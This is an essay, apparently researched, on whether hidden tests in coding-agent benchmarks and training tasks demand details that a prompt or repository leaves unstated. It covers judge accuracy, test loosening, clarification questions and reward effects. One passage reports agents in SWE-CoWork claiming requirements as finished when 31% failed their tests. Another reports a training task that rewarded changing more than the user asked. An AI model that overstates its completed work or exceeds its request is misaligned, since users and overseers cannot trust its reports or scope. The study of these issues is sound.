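Sentinel values, which stand for a missing or invalid result, can be inferable, like the "undefined" value that some Jinja filters return for an empty list, or arbitrary, like Django's "0-0-0".

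Other tests depend on private helper functions or on where the engineer made the fix. In django-13794, the template filter `add` returns an empty string when it should join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when a program needs it. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an engineer could fix this inside the filter and pass all the filter's tests. But another hidden test adds two lazy numbers with a plus sign, which works only if the engineer changes Django's lazy objects instead.

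Tests that check how the reference patch happened to be written are the hardest to repair by editing the prompt. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution. When the prompt lacked a value, string, ordering or signature, they could usually supply it in a short addition.

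## How reliably can reviewers tell the two kinds apart?

Most counts of unfair tests depend on someone's judgment that a reasonable solution would fail. Measuring how often such judgments are wrong requires tasks for which the correct judgment is already known. Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 such tasks from earlier audits and agents' results. They used 138 to develop the instructions for their two model judges and kept the other 206 for a final check.

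### Tasks with known answers

Human auditors had already found overspecified tests in 112 of the 206 tasks, 67 from the original SWE-bench and 45 from SWE-bench Pro. The other 94 were the tasks described earlier whose tests should be fair.

| Who flagged the task | Known overspecified tasks | Known fine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
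| GPT-6.1 Sol | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

GPT-6.1 Sol flagged everything that Claude flagged. Requiring both judges to agree therefore removed 13 of GPT's false alarms, but using Claude alone would have given the same result.

The judges caught 97% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-bench and 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the difference to the longer prompts in SWE-bench Pro, which state more names, signatures and messages.

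When run on whole benchmarks, the two model judges both flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. Their agreement, measured by κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.82 on the 206 tasks to 0.61 on Verified and 0.62 on Pro. On Verified, exactly one judge flagged 87 of the 500 tasks. All the judging, including the validation tasks, cost $94.

If the error rates from the 206 tasks also held for Verified, about 16 of the 117 flags would be wrong, and the judges would have missed about 12 overspecified tasks. These errors would nearly cancel out, so the 23% would be about right. But the 206 tasks are unusually clear cases, and the lower κ suggests that the full benchmark contains more doubtful ones. Nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on those. Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks known to be fine for SWE-bench Pro, so the false-alarm rate on that benchmark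 is unknown.

### How a judge reaches "0-0-0"

The judges' instructions set out a series of steps, which are easiest to follow using django-16667 as an example. The prompt is Slak's bug report, *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, which gives a web address that submits the year 1234567821345678 to a form. Python's date type can't hold a number that large, so it raises an `OverflowError` and the server returns an error page.

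1. The judge works out what the prompt says is wrong. Slak describes the crash and traces it to the method `value_from_datadict`, but doesn't say what the method should return instead.
2. The judge lists what the hidden test demands. The method must handle the oversized number without an error, and it must return exactly the string "0-0-0".
3. The judge marks each item as stated, settled by convention or open. The prompt states that the crash must stop. It doesn't mention "0-0-0", and the widget's existing behaviour points to a different value, because for other invalid dates the widget returns what the user submitted.
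4. For each open item, the judge describes a reasonable, correct fix that would fail. Here, an engineer could catch the new error and handle it like any other invalid date, by returning the submitted year, month and day. That stops the crash, but the test rejects it.
5. The judge chooses a score. The scale reserves its highest score, 4, for tests of details such as sentinel values, and "0-0-0" is one.

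The judge can reach this verdict without knowing how the widget treats other invalid dates, because several return values would be reasonable regardless. But knowing this makes the judge much more confident in the verdict.

### Loosening the tests

The judges only read text, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran code to check the judges' verdicts. If a test is overspecified, some patches that failed it should be correct, and removing the unfair requirement should let them pass.

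Aggarwal and Hu took the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and collected the patches that failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking any pass-to-pass test, which gave them 2,186 patches on 108 of the flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It was allowed to loosen only what the prompt left open, for example by replacing a check for an exact message with a check for the type of error. They accepted an edited test only if it still failed on the original code and still passed with the reference patch and with agents' patches that had already solved the task.

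The model produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged because it classified their tests as matching the prompt. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Weakening a test will let some failed patches pass, even if the original test was fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) then passed. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 13% to 45%) because five tasks accounted for 96 of those 120 patches.

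Those five tasks also show why a newly passing patch may still be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the patches for each task. In four of the tasks, the patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the loosened test no longer checked. A patch can therefore newly pass either because the original test was unfair or because the loosened test doesn't cover the patch's error.

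The same uncertainty affects the flagged tasks. In pylint-4661, a user asks pylint to stop storing data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The hidden test instead requires the user's cache directory. None of the 30 submissions solved the task, but all 30 passed after the model loosened the test. Aggarwal and Hu's example patch uses the location named in the issue. However, the loosened test accepts almost any full path containing `pylint`, so `/tmp/pylint` would pass too.

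If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would solve between 33 and 60 more tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits, not corrected scores.

The experiment also isn't fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was one of the two judges. In another run, where it didn't see the judges' explanations and could decline any task, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the other 79. This separates the two groups sharply, but to some extent the model was repeating its own earlier verdicts.

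### What a judge without the repository can't know

For the distinction between inferable and arbitrary requirements, the main weakness is that the judges never saw the repository.

A judge who can't see the existing code may flag a fair task. Suppose Django's widget had always returned "0-0-0" for impossible dates such as 30 February. An engineer who opened the file would have found this, so the test would have been fair. But the prompt and the new test would be the same, so the judge would probably still flag the task.

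A judge who relies on common practice can also miss an arbitrary requirement. Suppose a hidden test expects Python's standard `ValueError` for a bad setting, but the project raises its own `ConfigError` for every other one. The judge would probably accept the test because `ValueError` is common practice, but an engineer who followed the project's convention would fail it.

In django-13794, the repository makes the hidden test easier to defend but doesn't fully justify it. Paroz's issue, *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, concerns one template filter, but the test adds two lazy numbers. The merged change, *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, added support for `+` to Django's lazy objects, directly below code that already supported `%`. An engineer who saw that code might well have fixed the problem in the same place. Paroz also quotes Python's error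 message about being unable to join a string to a lazy object, which suggests the same fix. But neither clue rules out a fix inside the filter.

In django-11790, the test rejects a solution that has precedent in the repository. The issue is that a login form's username field no longer shows its `maxlength` attribute. The test requires the limit to be stored as the integer 255, but many agents stored the string "255", as another part of Django already does, which produces the same web page. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 23 patches with a looser test that checked the page instead of the stored value, and 22 passed.

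Their validation set probably can't show how often false alarms occur because the repository wasn't visible. The most important cases would be conventions that a careful engineer would find but many agents miss. Tasks with such conventions can't be among the 94 known to be fine, because nearly all the leading submissions solved those. Regrading doesn't help either, because the model that loosened the tests couldn't see the repository and might remove a requirement that the existing code settled. Patches that ignored the convention would then pass, and the false alarm would look like a confirmed fault.

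A judge with repository access would need to be able to search the project as it stood before the change, including its tests, documentation and settings. For each detail marked as settled by convention, the judge should have to cite the precedent and look for code that contradicts it. OpenAI gave its investigator agents this kind of access for SWE-bench Pro.

It is less clear whether a judge should also see the reference patch, which might make one particular solution look inevitable. When Aggarwal and Hu added the patch to the judges' material, the joint verdict changed on 5 of 138 tasks, compared with 6 when they repeated the original run. The two judges agreed with each other more often when they saw the patch, and κ rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

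### A benchmark with no prompt to lean on

*SWE-sweep* had to solve this problem because its agents receive no bug reports. They get a repository full of bugs and an instruction to fix as many as they can, so they can only learn what correct behaviour is from the repository itself.

Three models from different companies checked about 9,000 candidate bugs against the benchmark's rule about the repository's contract. The contract is the behaviour that the repository's documentation, types, tests and other code lead a reader to expect. The benchmark kept a bug only if all three models accepted its tests, which they did for 76% of the candidates.

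One accepted test covers NumPy's `np.putmask`, which overwrites selected values in an array. The test marks an array as read-only, calls the function and checks that it raises a `ValueError`. A programmer could predict this error without the bug report, because the closely related function `np.put` already raises it for a read-only array. The test also allows any wording for the error message.

The models rejected a similar-looking SciPy test. It also checks for a `ValueError`, here for an array with too many dimensions, but it requires the message "'a' must be 1-dimensional." The pull request introduced that message, so an equally correct fix with different wording would fail. The models also rejected an MLflow test that imports `_r_quote`, a private helper created by the fix, and a pip test that requires Git version 2.18.1 to be returned as (2, 18), so a function that returned (2, 18, 1)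 would fail.

In a human check of these judgments, for each of 50 bugs, most of the four reviewers accepted the tests. This is encouraging, but the check was fairly easy to pass, because the reviewers were co-authors of the paper and saw only bugs that the models had already approved. The result therefore suggests that few unfair tests got through, but it doesn't show how many fair ones the models had rejected.

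The reviewers also worked quickly. Each spent between 0.9 and 2.5 hours on the 50 bugs, or about one to three minutes per bug, and had to judge four criteria in that time. They could accept a bug with a single vote but had to explain a rejection in writing. Reviewers who had rejected a bug or felt unsure then saw the models' reasoning and could vote again, and 12 of those 22 votes changed to acceptance. Some of the changes may have been justified, because the models' reasoning often included facts that the reviewers hadn't seen.

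In a stricter check, an agent received only the repository and the hidden tests, and had to find evidence in the repository for every important expectation in the tests. It succeeded for 87.6% of the bugs. When the agent had to support only the main behaviour, it found evidence for nearly all of them. The most common source was an existing test (88.1%), followed by consistency within the code (82.4%), documentation written inside functions (57.9%) and similar functions elsewhere (39.3%).

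The gap between the two exercises fits the earlier distinction between form and content. A repository usually shows that behaviour is wrong, but it doesn't always settle every detail of the correction. The paper treats the remaining 12.4% as an upper limit on unfair tests, since the agent may have missed some evidence. That assumes the support it did find was good enough. In a project with mixed conventions, an agent searching for a matching precedent could find support for either choice.

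### Hard but fair

When no model solves a task, the task may be difficult, or its prompt may leave out something the tests require. Cuadron and Gupta had to tell these cases apart while building their benchmark of successive requests. A model had written each request from the developers' tests, so any omission was a flaw in the benchmark.

Cuadron and Gupta first had models attempt 14,921 candidate requests without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each request eight times, and GPT-5.6 then made eight attempts at each one that Claude never solved. Neither model solved 5,145 of them (34.5%). Two models then compared these requests with the hidden tests and looked for required behaviour that the text omitted. If the models found a gap and the request could still be part of the benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta had it rewritten. They had 294 requests rewritten. If the models found no gap and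 the developers' own code passed the tests, the request received the label "hard but fair". The final benchmark contains 575 requests with this label.

The label is only as reliable as the search for gaps, and a second review found many more problems in the candidate requests. Three models from different companies checked 6,688 requests, including ones that agents had already solved. They could read the existing code and the hidden tests but not the developers' solution. They judged whether a competent engineer would have all the publicly relevant behaviour needed to pass. All three immediately accepted 74.6% of the requests. For the other 1,699, they listed 8,539 missing requirements, about five per request.

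Cuadron and Gupta had models rewrite these requests until all three reviewers accepted the same text, and discarded 62 that remained in dispute. Of the requests in the finished benchmark, 22.7% had been rewritten in this second review. Reviewers may therefore have approved a request labelled hard but fair only after its wording changed.

The requests that neither model had solved were only slightly harder in the main experiment, where each model passed them 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the rest. That suggests most were solvable by then, because either the agents or the text had improved. Cuadron and Gupta have prepared a human review of 80 requests, but so far only models have judged whether the requests are adequate.

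### Obvious afterwards

Seeing the tests tells a reviewer what to look for, which can make a requirement seem easier to infer than it was. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) set out to measure foresight in agents, but their study also provides an unusual way to examine this effect. They collected pairs of pull requests in which the later one repaired a defect that the earlier one had introduced. Model judges kept a pair only if someone could reasonably have anticipated the defect.

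In one pair, a contributor changed how the testing tool pytest recognizes a virtual environment, which is a folder with its own copy of Python and its packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change, but the package manager conda doesn't create that file, and users reported the resulting failures 23 days later.

Agents then attempted the original changes without being told about the later defects. Across 11 models, they completed the requested change in 60.7% of cases on average, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When told about the defect, they handled it 91.2% of the time.

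The agents could usually write the fix but didn't notice the need for it. Patel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of foresight, which is probably right for many of the defects. But the original developers and their reviewers had missed every defect too, and the judges could see the later repair, so some defects may have seemed foreseeable only because the judges already knew about them. A hidden test for such a defect measures something useful, but we can't safely assume that any competent engineer would have known to handle it.

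### Strict and lenient judges

The choice of judge also affects how many tasks look unfair. In three of these studies, the OpenAI model flagged tasks most often, even though the studies used different tasks and instructions.

| What the judges objected to | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests known to be fine (Aggarwal and Hu) | 18% | 4% | None used |
| Tests of candidate bugs (*SWE-sweep*) | 20% | 12% | 16% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
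| Requests in the first round of review (Cuadron and Gupta) | 21.5% | 12.0% | 10.6% (GLM-5.2) |

We can call the objections mistakes only in the top row, because it is the only row with known answers. In the other two rows, the stricter model may have flagged real problems that the others missed.

The rule for combining votes matters as much as the models. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only when both judges objected, whereas *SWE-sweep* and Cuadron and Gupta acted on a single objection. If Aggarwal and Hu had done the same, they would have flagged 204 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 41% instead of 23%. It is sensible to leave out a bug after a single objection when there are thousands of others to choose from. But 41% would probably be too high an estimate of how many tests are unfair, since GPT-6.1 Sol objected to nearly one in five of the tests known to be fine.

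## Why not simply state every convention in the prompt?

If the prompt stated everything the hidden tests check, reviewers wouldn't have to argue about what an engineer could infer. But the task couldn't show whether an agent can work out those details itself. That ability matters because people who give work to coding agents leave a lot out.

### A program that reached outside its folder

Git is the standard tool for keeping old versions of a project. Committing files stores a snapshot of them, and checking out a snapshot writes its files back to disk. A programmer asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a minimal clone of git. The clone passed some simple tests, but a closer look revealed four problems. Two were violations of the written instructions, one for the `checkout` command and one for `diff`. The third was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program let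 users commit and modify files outside the repository.

Suppose a user of such a program commits `../notes.txt`, a file outside the project, in the folder above it. Checking out an older snapshot could then replace the current notes with an old version.

The task instructions didn't forbid this. The programmer, who also audits benchmarks, would therefore have marked a test for it as too strict. The obvious repair is to add a sentence to the prompt that rules out writing outside the repository. But an author who does this for every constraint and edge case ends up testing whether the agent can carry out a list of instructions. When the programmer ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, a few times on the same task, it did better on average, but 75% of its runs still let files outside the repository in. An explicit instruction might have hidden that weakness. (Both models are old by now, and newer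 ones may be more careful.)

The requirement looks inferable. There was no existing code to consult, but the prompt asked for a clone of git, and git refuses to add a file from outside the repository. The word "minimal" lets an engineer leave out much of what git does, but leaving out features doesn't require putting other files at risk. Users would take the safety of those files for granted, as they do the brakes in Kano's example.

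Both rules for auditing tests could nevertheless reject a test for this requirement. Both models skipped the requirement, so if the patches otherwise passed, ρ(q) is 2/2 and *TestJack*'s majority rule attributes the failure to the prompt. Under Aggarwal and Hu's rule, the verdict depends on whether a clone with this flaw counts as a reasonable, correct solution. A judge who only checks that the listed commands work would accept the clone and call the test overspecified. Rules that protect agents from unfair failures can therefore also remove tests for requirements that most agents overlook.

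### What SWE-bench Pro adds to the prompt

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and states the details in its prompts. Each prompt has a list of requirements and a problem statement written like a GitHub issue. If the task involves new or changed public functions, an interface section gives their names, arguments and file locations. People write the requirements while consulting the tests and the reference patch. If a test checks for a particular log message, the requirements give that exact message.

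Deng and colleagues make these additions partly because the original material often contains very little information. One commit had no description, only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". (A vCard is a file of contact details.) Because the agent can't join the discussion around an issue, they put what it needs to know in the prompt. They compare the list of requirements to the specifications engineers commonly work from.

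Their rewritten vCard issue requires the importer to handle standard fields such as names and phone numbers as it does for versions 2.1 and 3.0, and to ignore unknown fields without stopping. An engineer would probably have learned the first requirement by reading the existing importer. Because the rewritten issue states it, the task can't show whether the agent would have done the same.

The other reason is fairness. Deng and colleagues drop some of the projects' own tests as irrelevant or too broad and reuse the rest unchanged. The interface section gives the names those tests call, so that a good solution doesn't fail for choosing different ones.

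The longest example comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. Its import tool gets book data from Amazon and ISBNdb, and the issue is a request to add Google Books as a fallback. The table compares some of the added details with the original problem statement. The judgments in the last column are provisional because the existing code could determine more of these details.

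| Added detail | Could an engineer have inferred it? |
|---|---|
| New source identifiers must extend a record's existing list instead of replacing it | Probably, since adding a source shouldn't erase the others |
| If Google Books returns several matches, log a warning and skip the book | Mostly, since the problem statement already asks for no result in that case |
| Use Google Books only if the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true` | Probably not, since this is a decision about how the service should behave |
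| Name the main new function `stage_from_google_books` | Only roughly, since many names would fit |

A careful engineer might work out the first two rows without being told. The last two are much closer to arbitrary, and testing them without telling the agent would be hard to defend. SWE-bench Pro handles all four the same way.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the additions by removing the requirements and the interface, leaving only the problem statement. GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They conclude that with less guidance, the agents wrote more varied solutions, including valid ones that the tests rejected.

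That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the additions also give the agent part of the design. The Open Library interface divides the work into a function that fetches a book's data, another that converts it and a third that stages it for import. An agent that starts with this plan has fewer decisions to get wrong. The experiment can't separate this help from the removal of unfair failures. To do so, someone would have to check how many of the failed patches written from the short prompts were in fact correct.

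Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores measure how well a model implements a change after receiving significant detail, not how well it resolves ambiguity. They also say that real tasks can be underspecified and call the setting without requirements "potentially interesting".

### Details that nobody tests

An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks found that the requirements often go well beyond what an agent needs to pass the tests. In a task from the email service Tutanota, the tests cover the core behaviour, but the requirements also describe implementation details that no test checks.

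The Open Library example suggests how this can happen. Its interface lists every public class and function that the reference patch created or changed. Among them are `BaseLookupWorker`, a general class for looking up books in the background, and a more specific class for Amazon built on it. Another engineer might have organized the same work without a shared base class, and users wouldn't have noticed the difference. One requirement is to replace the Amazon-only logic in a particular script with `stage_bookworm_metadata`, although Deng and colleagues write that the requirements specify behaviour and don't prescribe an implementation.

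Stating a detail in the prompt that the tests don't check makes the task less informative. The agent learns how someone else solved the problem, so the score is a weaker measure of its design ability. The agent can also ignore the detail and still pass, so the score is a poor measure of whether it follows instructions.

Longer prompts also don't make up for bad tests. In a SWE-bench Pro task from NodeBB, which is forum software, the prompt requires that people be able to register with an invitation but no email address. The tests all include an email address, so they never check this requirement. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests pass only if the code returns "false" when checking whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is "true", so an agent that implements the written requirement correctly will fail. Even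 with the longer prompts, OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the benchmark's public tasks to be broken.

The evidence therefore counts against only part of SWE-bench Pro's approach. SWE-bench Pro is right that some details have to be in the prompt if the tests check them. The mistake was to use the reference patch as a guide to what the agent should know, because a patch contains conventions, product decisions and incidental design choices, and nothing in it distinguishes them.

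### What people leave out, and how they judge the result

Users of coding agents rarely write a page of requirements before work begins. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates such users based on recorded sessions. In one of its profiles, a language model plays a busy colleague who opens with a short, vague overview and lets the agent explore. The colleague brings up missing requirements one at a time, and only when the agent's work makes them relevant. The colleague lets the agent decide "mechanics outside the actual goal", but approves the result only when every externally visible part of the task is right.

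This profile is one of several possible styles, and it doesn't show how many real users behave this way. But it describes a kind of request that a fully specified prompt rules out. The user has requirements and will enforce them, but mentions them late and expects the agent to handle the rest.

Maintainers of open-source projects also apply standards that aren't written in the issue. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of these patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches came from whom.

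The reviewers would have merged about 68% of the human patches. Adjusted for that baseline, they would have rejected about half of the agّents' patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches ignored the repository's standards, while others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The last two problems are mostly faults that the tests should have caught, so the study doesn't show how many patches fell short on conventions alone. Its results are consistent with what He and colleagues found about passing patches that lacked a changelog entry or other expected work.

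The researchers asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer objects. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers thought better prompting might remove many of the code quality problems.

If maintainers reject about a third of the baseline changes, which their own projects had accepted, they don't all apply one fixed set of standards. Some of the difference may come from standards that have changed since the original merge. An author who tried to list everything a maintainer might object to would end up with one reviewer's preferences, which another reviewer of the same project might not share.

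The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the hidden tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result and the audits that found many overspecified tests can both be right, because most failed patches may be wrong. The sample is also so small that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

### What AI companies expect of their models

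In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions "only literally", which makes a model least useful in the cases its user didn't foresee. The other is when a model "privately decides" what someone really wants and so puts its own judgment in place of theirs. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, look for other evidence of what the person wants, and ask for clarification when it needs to. If a request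 is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy more than one reading where possible.

Some of the guidance applies fairly directly to code. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the Spec's five core values, includes following professional norms and producing work people can rely on. A new subsection covers how the model should use context to understand what people intend. For a coding agent, the repository is a large part of that context. An agent that reads a project's contribution guide and adds the changelog entry the guide requires is doing what the Spec describes, even if the user never mentioned one.

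The harder cases are those where professional norms and the user's wishes could conflict. If the scikit-learn agent removes the unused `copy` argument, it may follow good practice and still break code that the user wanted to keep working. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples don't help with difficult cases, because in them several considerations all support the same answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar purpose but, according to Mowshowitz, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action.

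These documents describe the companies' aims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Still, the guidance is relevant to task design. A benchmark that states every convention can't measure whether a model meets this part of its developer's standard. Penalizing the model for missing one particular error message doesn't measure this either, because the model couldn't infer that message from the user's intentions.

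### Asking instead of guessing

A human engineer who gets a vague request can also ask for clarification. Most benchmarks don't allow this, so the prompt has to include everything a short conversation would have settled, and the agent has to guess whatever is missing. One can reasonably object that an agent that guesses wrong under these conditions might have done well in a real job.

Agents that can ask questions don't always ask well. *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a method for choosing questions, identifies two kinds of error. An agent may ask a question that is irrelevant or that the requirements already answer, or it may fail to ask a necessary one. The paper compares its method with simpler ones, including Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume, which lets the model decide whether to ask. It reports that such approaches often miss necessary questions.

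Each method could ask up to five questions per task, and *CONTRA* scored them with a measure called F1. This combines the share of necessary questions that the agent asked with the share of its questions that were necessary. With precision P and recall R, the formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task leaves open four points that the agent should ask about. The agent asks five questions, and two of them address those points. Then P is 2/5, R is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.44. An agent that asked only those two questions would have a P of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. The second agent scores higher because it didn't waste the user's time with unnecessary questions, although both learned the same things. *CONTRA*'s method had the highest F1 with all four agents it tested, and it also scored higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

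Questions take up the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) lists reducing that burden among the aims of its work on better questions. An engineer who asked whether to write a changelog entry, when the contribution guide already requires one, would soon annoy a colleague. An agent should ask about points that the repository leaves open and the user cares about, so it first has to distinguish inferable conventions from real gaps.

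### When the requirements are spread across a company

Asking colleagues about requirements is a central part of the job in SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes a simulated software company with 101 assignments, each in a different repository. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with simulated coworkers, these colleagues answer a question if it supplies enough context.

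Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Agents also overrated their work, since 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. Opus and GPT-6 Astra, the two best models, passed about 63% of the tests that check for the requested change, but each fully completed less than 8% of its assignments.

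The researchers also gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, which is close to what SWE-bench Pro does. This raised their test scores by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed didn't improve. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the whole process of gathering requirements, reconciling them, building the change and checking it.

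Part of the explanation may be that when a grader requires every check to pass, better information can improve the work a good deal without changing the share of completed tasks. If an assignment had 20 independent checks, an agent that passed each with a probability of 63% would pass all 20 about once in 10,000 attempts. At 79%, it would still succeed less than 1% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since real checks aren't independent and agents did complete some assignments. The test scores are better evidence of how much the missing requirements hurt the work, and by that measure the effect was substantial.

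Stating everything in the initial prompt may also be unrealistic when requirements change during the work, because users can't state a requirement they haven't thought of yet. In a preliminary evaluation on 11 tasks, *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found that agents broke existing code more often when simulated users had changing or unconstrained requirements.

### A manager who knows more than the prompt

One proposal is for benchmarks to restore some of this conversation. The task author writes two sets of instructions. The agent receives the general request, much as an engineer would, and a language model playing the manager receives the details. The model answers if the agent asks about one of those details, but doesn't respond if its instructions don't cover the question. The grader could also count how many questions the agent asked.

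In the scikit-learn task, for example, an agent could ask what to do about the unused `copy` argument, and the manager would say to deprecate it. A hidden test could then fairly check for the deprecation, because any agent that thought to ask would have learned of it.

The exact wording of the warning would remain a problem. An engineer wouldn't normally ask which sentence to use, and a manager wouldn't normally have one in mind. The same is true of the name of the helper function `get_annotation` in the pylint task. A manager whose notes contained that name could reveal it, but this would only give the agent the SWE-bench Pro interface section through a conversation. A more realistic manager would behave like the busy colleague in *SWE-WhatIf* and leave the name to the agent. If the tests then rejected the agent's choice, the tests would clearly be at fault.

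Simulated managers may give away too much, and it isn't obvious whether a sentence with two parts counts as one question or two. *ClarEval* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using fixed rules instead of a language model. It takes clear programming exercises, removes or blurs some of the information, and compares the agent's questions with a list of trigger words and phrases. This makes the answers consistent, but an agent could ask a sensible question in words that aren't on the list. The simulated user would then be too strict, much like a test that accepts only one error message.

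A manager also can't help an agent that doesn't notice the problem. In the git task, the manager's notes could say that the program must never touch files outside the repository. An agent that asked about `../notes.txt` would get a clear answer, though a good engineer might not need one. An agent that never considered such a path wouldn't ask, and would fail for the same reason GPT-5 mini did.

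## Where should a training task draw the line?

If a few unfair tests lower a benchmark's scores, auditors can later estimate by how much. Training on the same tests changes the model, which can affect its work on unrelated projects.

### What one arbitrary name does to the reward

Suppose a hidden test calls a new function by the name in the reference patch, although *k* names would have been equally reasonable. A model makes eight correct attempts and picks one of the names at random each time. The chance that all eight fail is

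(1 − 1/k)⁸

This is about 10% for four possible names and 92% for 100.

As in the scikit-learn example, training credits each attempt relative to the others. A common formula for this credit, called the advantage, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. If exactly one matches, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the advantages are

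matching attempt: (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.65

each other attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.38

The update therefore strongly favours one of eight equally good solutions. The test mostly wastes computing time when there are 100 possible names, but with four it produces a false signal about nine times in ten.

If the model matched the tests only by luck, these signals would point in different directions on different tasks and partly cancel out. They add up when the model can match the tests more often than chance, for example by remembering the project's code.

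An inferable convention produces similar advantages, but the update favours reading the surrounding code, which is useful on other tasks too. Suppose every existing endpoint in a web service returns IDs as strings, and a hidden test requires the new endpoint to do the same. In six attempts, the model reads the existing endpoints and passes. In two others, it doesn't read them, returns numeric IDs and fails. The passing attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the failing ones −1.73.

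### Flawed tasks that survive a filter

The same pattern appears in real training runs. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym by having Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate every check in the fail-to-pass tests. Unlike Aggarwal and Hu's judges, the two models saw relevant code from the repository, and they didn't count a detail as a fault if the repository settled it.

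For each suspicious check, agents wrote patches that followed the prompt but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail, and then ran the tests. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected such a patch and at least one model maintained that the patch was reasonable. This happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). The true share may be somewhat lower, since two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks and both agreed in only 33 cases that the prompt and repository left the detail open.

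Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 512 of the original tasks. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts at 77 of these tasks, 57 of which had an unfair test. The model learns only from groups of attempts in which rewards differ, and those 57 tasks had little influence on training because they supplied less than 1% of these groups. Another 85 tasks had an unfair test that the model sometimes passed, and they supplied 19.5% of these groups.

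Builders often drop tasks that the model never solves. Doing so here would have removed 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups through which flawed tasks affected the model.

Such a filter would keep pandas-53409, a task that closely resembles the scikit-learn example. The prompt asks the model to deprecate passing JSON text directly to `read_json`, a function in the data library pandas. It doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the project's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the required text and passed, probably because the model remembered it from pandas. Four others failed only because of their wording.

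Unfair tests can also reward a model for doing more than the user asked. Moto is a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so programmers can test their code without using the real ones. In the task moto-5137, the user asks for one function to return long results in pages, but the tests require the same change to a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change and failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one rewarded.

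To test whether fairer tasks train better models, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. They also trained on the original set with its never-solved tasks replaced. The table shows the average percentage of benchmark tasks solved over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
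| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
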